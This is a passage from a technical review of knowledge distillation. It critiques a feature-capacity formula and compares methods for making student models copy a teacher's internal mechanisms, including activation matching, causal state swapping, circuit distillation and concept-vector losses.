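The formula cannot be correct in general. At zero sparsity ($\alpha = 0$), the logarithm is zero and the formula divides by zero, but Sarkar and Deka write that it equals 1, meaning that each always-active feature needs its own dimension. As features become denser, the estimated capacity falls to about 2.7 features per dimension, at a sparsity of about 0.63, and then rises without limit. At a sparsity of 0.1, the formula gives 10.5 features per dimension, although features that are active 90% of the time would interfere constantly.

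Pythia's measured sparsity is far from that range, so this error doesn't directly invalidate the estimates for Pythia. However, at the teacher's width of 1,024, the formula allows 27,568 features, about 1,100 fewer than the researchers counted in that layer. The discrepancy is only 4%, but it shows that the limit is approximate, while the argument treats it as a hard cutoff. Results in compressed sensing often hold only up to a constant factor, and a different constant would change every estimate in proportion.

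The theoretical argument also has a gap. Sarkar and Deka use the data processing inequality, the theorem that later processing cannot recover information that an earlier step destroyed. But a narrow layer does not necessarily destroy information, because even a single real number can in principle encode any amount of it in its digits. The inequality does not determine the practical limit, which is how many features later layers can read with simple operations and tolerable interference.

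The number of features also depends on the dictionary's size. With 32,768 entries, the autoencoder could not have found many more than 28,665 features, and a larger dictionary would probably split some of them. If a dictionary twice as large had twice as many live entries and the same number active at once, then by the formula a student of width 128 would have room for about 6,000 features instead of 3,446, even though neither the teacher nor the student had changed.

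Sarkar and Deka report similar required widths for three layers (1,065 to 1,186) and take this as evidence that the estimate is robust. For layer 8, however, their description of the training gives about 7,400 active features, while their table of measurements gives 235. With 7,400 features, the required width would be about 10,600 by their formula.

The fit to the observed losses is weak evidence for the formula, because it rests on five students and both the predictions and the losses simply decrease with width. Sarkar and Deka report another curve that fits even better, with one more adjustable number:

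$$\text{loss} = 11.6\, d^{-0.47} + 0.13$$

This curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation without using the feature counts. For students wider than the teacher, the capacity formula predicts that the loss will stay near 0.6, whereas this curve predicts about 0.36 at a width of 4,096. The widest of the five students also has over 20 times as many weights as the narrowest, which would probably lower its loss whether or not width limits the number of features a student can represent.

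The student with the same width as the teacher raises the most serious problem. Its loss was 0.586, and by the formula, missing features account for only about 0.001 of this. Sarkar and Deka call the rest an architectural baseline that only a different objective or depth could reduce. But this student has the same depth and width as the teacher, so the teacher's own weights would bring its loss to zero, and neither geometry nor architecture can explain the 0.586. Insufficient training is a more likely cause, since each student trained on about 490 million tokens, little more than one token per weight for the widest student. When the researchers trained the narrowest student for a third longer, its loss fell by another 2.8%, so it had not reached its minimum either.

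The paper also tests the formula on 48 configurations of a small artificial network whose features were known in advance. Predicted and observed losses had a correlation of 0.93, which supports the idea that sparser features need less room. However, the paper calls the formula's predictions an upper bound, while its theorem presents the same quantity as a lower bound.

### Which features survived

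Sarkar and Deka trained linear probes for six concepts on the middle layer of the teacher and of three students. For each concept, they used 2,000 texts with the concept and 2,000 without it, and averaged the activations over each text.

| Concept | Teacher | Student of width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| French | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Code | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Sports | 96.5% | 94.1% |
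| Legal text | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Medical text | 97.6% | 97.1% |

All six concepts remained about as readable in the narrowest student as in the teacher. Sarkar and Deka interpret the small changes as the student reallocating its limited capacity, but each probe had only 800 test texts, so the rise for code, for example, could be chance. They suggest the concepts survived because hundreds of dictionary features support each one, and enough of these remain even after the student loses most features overall. The loss would then come from thousands of narrow features that each matter very little.

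That is plausible, but the probes cannot confirm it. Six concepts need at most six of the 128 dimensions, so they would fit even if every feature needed its own dimension. A text's words also show whether it is French or about sports, so probes would probably find these concepts in a language model of the same width trained without a teacher. The experiment did not include such a model as a control, so it shows that the student has the information, but not that the information came from the teacher.

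The Pythia and SUB experiments examined different layers, and their concepts differ in how much they affect the outputs, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Whether a text is French changes the probability of almost every likely next word, so a student cannot come close to its teacher's predictions without keeping track of the language. In SUB, a student trained with KL could recognise the species accurately while its final layer carried almost no information about the attribute. KL training puts strong pressure on a student to learn the first kind of concept and little pressure to learn the second, even when the student has room for both.

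To test the capacity formula itself, researchers would have to track individual features. They could rank the teacher's dictionary features by importance and check which ones a probe can still read in each student. If the formula is right, the probe's success should drop sharply near rank 3,446 in the student of width 128 and near rank 6,892 in the student of width 256. A gradual decline, or a drop at the same rank in both students, would be evidence against the formula. Sarkar and Deka propose a test of this kind as future work.

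## Training a student to copy internal mechanisms

Developers who can read the teacher's activations need not rely on its outputs alone. They can add a term to the loss that rewards the student for resembling the teacher internally:

$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{internal}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the internal term. A low value of that term shows only that the student met its training target. Determining whether the student acquired a causal feature requires knowing what the term compares and running tests that were not part of the training.

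### Matching activations

FitNets, a method from 2015, trains an intermediate layer of the student to predict an intermediate layer of the teacher. The layers may differ in width, so a small extra network $r$ converts the student's activation first:

$$L_{\text{internal}} = \| r(h_{\text{student}}) - h_{\text{teacher}} \|^2$$

After this stage the student goes through ordinary distillation. Tran, Gabbouj and Iosifidis (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation By Sparse Representation Matching*, point out that the student itself never uses the converted activations, so the teacher's layer influences the student's features only indirectly.

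The squared error also gives most weight to whatever varies most in the teacher's layer, whether or not it affects the teacher's output. Suppose the layer holds two uncorrelated values, $a$ with a variance of 9 and $b$ with a variance of 0.25, and the output depends only on $b$. A student with room for only one value minimizes the error by storing $a$, which leaves an average error of 0.25 rather than the 9 left by storing $b$. A student with room for both would copy both, but its later layers might still not use $b$. Wu and colleagues developed causal distillation to address this problem.

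Tran and colleagues used a different target, approximating the teacher's activation at each location in an image as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary, much as a sparse autoencoder does. The student has its own dictionary and learns to predict which entry fits best at each location and the average strength of each entry across the image. On CIFAR-100, their student scored 67.6% without a teacher, 73.3% with ordinary distillation, 72.0% with FitNets and 74.7% with the dictionary. FitNets did slightly worse than ordinary distillation even though it includes ordinary distillation as its second stage.

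In a more direct comparison of the two kinds of internal training, a linear classifier on the student's features scored 70.0% after FitNets training and 69.1% after dictionary training. When the whole network was trained further, the FitNets student reached only 68.1%, while the dictionary student reached 72.0%. Evidently, a student can carry readable information from its teacher's layer yet gain almost nothing from it in later training. All these figures measure task performance, so they don't show whether the student's dictionary entries affect its answers in the same way as the teacher's.

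Activation matching is still used. *USAD* (2025) trains a 12-layer audio model from two teachers by matching activations at the student's layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, with a separate prediction network for each teacher.

### Causal distillation by swapping states

Wu and colleagues train the student on the effect of an internal state instead of on the state itself. Their models are versions of BERT, which predicts missing words. In their illustration, the teacher has six layers, the student has three, and the researchers have aligned the student's layer 2 with the teacher's layers 3 and 4. One training step works as follows:

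1. Both models process "The water ___ solid." The program saves their activations for the second word, "water", at the aligned layers.
2. Both models process "I ate some ___." At the aligned layers, the program overwrites the activations for "ate" with the saved ones for "water".
3. Each model completes its computation. The teacher now predicts "pizza", and the student predicts "salad".
4. Training moves the student's altered probabilities towards the teacher's altered probabilities.

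No text determines the right answer for this mixture of two sentences. The target is whatever the teacher predicts after the swap. If $x_1$ is the sentence that supplies the activations and $x_2$ the one that receives them, the internal loss is

$$L_{\text{internal}} = \mathrm{CE}\Big(T\big(x_2;\ h_T \leftarrow h_T(x_1)\big),\ S\big(x_2;\ h_S \leftarrow h_S(x_1)\big)\Big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is equivalent to the KL divergence as a training loss.

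This loss can detect a student that stores a value without using it. Suppose the teacher stores a number at one position and outputs it. The student stores the same number at the aligned position but computes its output from a second copy elsewhere. On ordinary inputs, the two models have identical outputs and identical activations at the aligned position. But if the number is 3 in one input and 7 in another, swapping in the second input's activation at that position changes the teacher's output from 3 to 7, while the student still outputs 3.

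Swapping also needs no map between the two models' coordinates, since each model receives its own activations. For the same reason, it does not determine which direction represents a concept. If the teacher stores $(a, b)$ and the student stores $(a+b,\ b)$, swapping the whole vector has the same effect in both. To train the student on $a$ alone, researchers would have to swap one component in each model, which requires knowing the two directions beforehand.

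Wu and colleagues averaged their results over 15 training runs. For six-layer students, swapping reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.69 to 13.59. Their average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 75.8 to 76.7. For three-layer students, perplexity fell from 29.51 to 24.85 and the average GLUE score rose from 67.4 to 69.4.

These gains in task performance don't establish that the students' internal states came to play the same roles as the teacher's. The six-layer students scored between 76.7 and 76.8 on GLUE whether the researchers aligned all the layers, one middle layer, or two late layers, so the scores don't show which alignment is right. A direct test would apply the swaps to new sentence pairs and compare the teacher's and student's altered outputs. Training with deliberately mismatched layers would show how much of the gain comes from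 the extra training signal alone.

### Mechanisms defined by changes to the input

A different group, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, defined a mechanism without examining activations. They assume that a process $g$ generates each input from a list of attributes $z$, such as an object's shape and its background. A model $f$ uses the set of attributes $I$ on an example if changing all the other attributes leaves its output the same:

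$$f(g(z')) = f(g(z)) \quad \text{for every } z' \text{ with } z'_I = z_I$$

A classifier that recognises a cow against any background uses only attributes of the cow. The complete list of attributes always satisfies the definition, because no other attributes are left to change, so only the smallest set is informative. The definition also does not cover how a network computes its answer, so two networks that find the larger of two numbers in different ways would share every mechanism. A match in this sense supports a claim about behaviour, although a more demanding one than a match on ordinary test data supports.

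The researchers built images with three clues to the correct class: a CIFAR-10 photograph, a picture of clothing, and the position of a box of random pixels. They varied which clues appeared in the teacher's data, the student's data and the test data, and trained students with the same architecture as the teacher. When the box was present in both training sets, ordinary distillation produced students that relied on it almost perfectly and made little use of the photograph. Students could also acquire a mechanism their teacher didn't have, by learning to use the clothing when it appeared only in their own data, as long as the box was there too.

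One remedy was Jacobian matching, which penalises differences in how the two models' outputs respond to small changes in each pixel:

$$L_{\text{internal}} = \| J_{\text{student}}(x) - J_{\text{teacher}}(x) \|^2$$

If the teacher ignores the box, its outputs barely change when those pixels change, and training penalizes the student for responding to them. This holds even when the box always agrees with the correct class, so that the outputs alone give no reason to ignore it. In the experiments, students matched the teacher's mechanisms somewhat better and learned less from clues found only in their own data. However, the effects were small, and the KL divergence often rose when the two training sets contained different clues.

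The other remedy was contrastive training. A small extra network takes one activation from the teacher and one from the student, both from the layer before the output, and predicts whether they came from the same image. The student learns to make this prediction easier. Of the three losses, this one brought the students' outputs closest to the teacher's and strongly reduced the students' use of the box. But it reduced reliance on the box and the clothing even when both training sets contained them. That may be desirable, but a student that ignores a clue its teacher uses has not copied that mechanism.

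Contrastive training also lowered accuracy by around 40%. Wu, Lubana and colleagues suggest that longer training might eliminate this drop, but they did not test that. They also warn against treating any of these effects as general.

### Circuit distillation

Both input-based methods leave the student's internal computation unspecified. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) instead selects parts of the teacher for the student to copy. The method works on attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A circuit is a set of such components that together perform a task.

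The first step pairs heads in the two models. The researchers replace one head's output with its average, which removes whatever information it carried about the current input, and measure the model's accuracy. They define the impact of a student head and of a teacher head as

$$\Delta_S = P_S - P_S^{\text{ablated}} \qquad \Delta_T = P_S - P_T^{\text{ablated}}$$

where $P_S$ is the student's normal accuracy. Each student head's partner is the teacher head with the most similar impact. Because both formulas start from the student's accuracy, it cancels:

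$$|\Delta_S - \Delta_T| = |P_T^{\text{ablated}} - P_S^{\text{ablated}}|$$

The method therefore pairs student and teacher heads by the accuracy that remains after ablation, rather than by the drop in accuracy. Suppose the student normally scores 72% and the teacher 85%. If removing a student head lowers accuracy by 5 points, to 67%, the method pairs it with a teacher head whose removal also leaves 67%, a drop of 18 points. A teacher head whose removal lowers accuracy by 5 points leaves 80%, so it is a poor match. With either measure, two heads that do different jobs can have the same effect on accuracy.

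The second step makes the paired heads more similar. For a batch of inputs, the researchers compute a table of dot products between every two activations of the student's head, and another for the teacher's head. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity between these tables after centring:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_S, K_T \rangle}{\|K_S\|\,\|K_T\|}$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 if two paired heads arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and scale. The internal loss is the sum of $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ over all pairs of heads. Training changes only the student's circuit heads, which make up 11–15% of its attention heads.

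Wadhwa and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as the teacher and versions with 1 and 3 billion as students. One task was to remember which object is in which box, and the other was to infer what a character believes, such as where Sarah thinks her book is after Tom moves it without her seeing. The teacher scored 85% on the first task and 76% on the second.

| Student's training | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
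|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 72% | 55% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 75% | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 73% | 77% | 59% | 62% |
| The same, plus CKA with random partners | 58% | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| The same, plus CKA with whole teacher layers | 74% | 79% | 59% | 63% |
| The same, plus CKA with matched partners | 77% | 82% | 64% | 65% |

The students with random partners did worse than untrained ones. This shows that a wrong target does damage, but it doesn't show that the matched partners are the right ones. Comparing matched heads with whole layers is more informative because whole layers are also a plausible target. Matched heads did better than whole layers by 2 to 5 points, but the 2-point difference was not statistically significant.

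The revised version of the paper also examines the internals of the 1-billion-parameter student on the box task. Average CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone. Because the loss directly rewarded this similarity, the result shows only that the similarity extends to new prompts. The attention patterns of three student heads, which were paired with teacher heads that fetch the object's name, are more informative. The share of their attention directed to the correct object rose from 37% before training to 56% afterwards.

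A causal test replaced one head's output with its output on a scrambled prompt and measured the effect on the correct answer. The researchers ranked the paired heads by this effect in each model. Training the student to copy the teacher's internals raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone. This is the best evidence that copying a teacher's internals can transfer causal roles, because the researchers measured the effect in both models. However, the test covered only 34 pairs of heads, one task and one size of student. It also measured how much each head matters, which does not establish that a direction within a head has the same meaning in both models.

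### Supervising attention without pairing heads

In *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026), the teacher, Qwen3-14B, reads hospital discharge summaries and writes diagnosis codes such as N18.9 one character at a time, so each choice occurs at a known token. Saha Roy ranked the heads in each model by their causal effect on these choices and averaged the attention of the top 40, instead of pairing individual heads. The student learned from the teacher's written reasoning and also learned to direct its average attention to the same stretches of text as the teacher.

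The evaluation copied the outputs of the student's own top attention heads from its run on one patient's summary into its run on another's, then measured how much of the original choice this restored. A score of 1 means it restored as much as copying every head. For choices between similar codes, SmolLM3-3B, a student from another model family, scored 0.42 before training, 0.48 to 0.53 after training on the teacher's reasoning alone, and 0.77 with the attention target. The gain disappeared when the target was built from unselected teacher heads.

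This causal result shows that a few of the student's heads came to contribute more to its decision. It is not evidence that those heads run the teacher's algorithm, and Saha Roy does not claim that they do. Three other measures of mechanism did not distinguish the two kinds of student, task accuracy did not improve, and a second student, Qwen3-4B, gained only 0.027.

### Concept vectors and dictionary features as targets

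A training target can also be a single direction. Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, obtain one from a large image model, DINO, using example pictures of a concept such as colour. They train a small network to convert DINO's activations into the student's coordinates, then find the vector $v$ that separates the examples from other pictures. The student's extra loss is

$$L_{\text{internal}} = |\cos(\nabla_h L,\ v)|$$

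where $\nabla_h L$ is the gradient of its ordinary loss with respect to the activation. When the cosine is zero, a small step along $v$ does not change the ordinary loss, so the student has stopped relying on the concept locally. Using $1 - |\cos|$ instead would make it rely on the concept more. Unlike activation matching, this loss targets a direction's effect.

The version they recommend for intermediate layers loses that property. It replaces $L$ with the average squared distance between the activation and the typical activations of its class. As they define it, the gradient is then

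$$2(h - \bar P)$$

where $\bar P$ is the average of those typical activations. The loss now discourages images of one class from differing along $v$. This changes what the layer represents but puts no direct constraint on how later layers use it.

The main test used handwritten digits whose colour identified the digit during training but misled the classifier afterwards. The original student scored 0.1%. It scored 27.0% with a colour vector from the student itself and 41.8% with one from the teacher, DINO. The teacher's vector was more useful, but the student learned to stop using colour, so the experiment doesn't show that it acquired a working colour feature from the teacher.

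Gupta and colleagues also report that the score for sensitivity to the unwanted concept fell from 0.52 to 0.21 for colour and, when classifying faces by gender, from 0.78 to 0.13 for age. This score was originally defined as the share of images for which a small step along the vector pushes the prediction one way, so 0.5 means no consistent effect. If they use the score in that sense, 0.13 would mean that the student reacts to age in the opposite direction rather than ignoring it.

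Recent methods use dictionary features and steering vectors during training, but none of the three described here trains a student to reproduce a teacher's dictionary features. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a frozen sparse autoencoder, trained on a reference model, to track features while that model is fine-tuned. *SAEPO* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to help assign credit for rewards in reinforcement learning. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) passes a core of 197 features from one autoencoder to the next, not from one language model to another.

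*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to distillation, building a vector from the difference between the student's activations on the teacher's answer and on its own answer to the same prompt. This method needs no map between models, but the vector reflects how the student represents the teacher's text and may have no counterpart in the teacher. In work by Blank and colleagues, student models learned a steering vector without an internal loss, but they started from the teacher's weights.

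### Finding the corresponding parts

Any method that compares a student's layers or heads with a teacher's can make a surviving mechanism look lost if it pairs the wrong ones. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with its student DistilGPT-2, which has six. With layers numbered from 0, the student's last layer, layer 5, had a CKA similarity of 0.31 with GPT-2's layer 5 but 0.79 with GPT-2's last layer, layer 11.

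They then looked for two known circuits. One completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year. GPT-2 gave 85.5% of its probability to valid years and the student 75.0%. Head 1 in the student's layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as head 1 in GPT-2's layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student moved the mechanism into its shallower network. But the student started with copies of every other GPT-2 layer. If its layer 4 was a copy of GPT-2's layer 9, as the matching head numbers suggest, the student simply kept a head it had inherited.

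The other circuit solves the problem with Mary and John, in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time and the student 35.2%, so the student usually preferred the wrong name. The attention patterns of some student heads correlated with those of GPT-2's name-copying heads at up to 0.78, but none of these student heads attended selectively to the right name.

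The researchers attribute the failure to missing parts of the circuit, because 19 of the 26 heads they list for it are in GPT-2's layers 6 to 11. This explanation is incomplete, since the student also received copies of some of those later layers. The circuit works in stages, with later heads using the output of earlier ones, so removing every other layer can break the sequence even if many of the individual heads remain. A loss that compares heads one at a time would not necessarily repair it.

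### Meeting the target without using it

A student can also reach a low internal loss while computing its answers with other components. CKA between two heads can reach 1 even if the student's later layers don't use its head's output. Wadhwa and colleagues checked for this by fixing every attention head outside the circuit at its average output. The 3-billion-parameter student still scored 79% on the box task, against 82% with all its heads working. After ordinary distillation of all the weights, the scores were 71% and 78%, so that student depended more on heads outside the circuit.

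Part of this advantage comes from freezing the heads outside the circuit, which kept most of the computation inside it. When the same circuit heads were trained on the teacher's answers without CKA, the student scored 75% with the circuit alone and 77% overall.

All the methods that specify a target also depend on someone having found the right one. When Gupta and colleagues used teachers trained on coloured digits in which colour predicted the digit more and more reliably, the student's score fell from 40.5% to 23.6%, below the 27.0% it achieved with its own colour vector. A teacher that does not distinguish colour from digit provides a poor direction for either. If the target is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, it could also change between training runs of the autoencoder.

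Circuit distillation also requires the student to already show a weak version of the ability, because otherwise ablating its heads would give no useful basis for pairing them. Before distillation, the 1-billion-parameter student's circuit alone answered 65% of the box questions correctly, compared with 14% for guessing, so the training strengthened and reshaped a mechanism the student already had.
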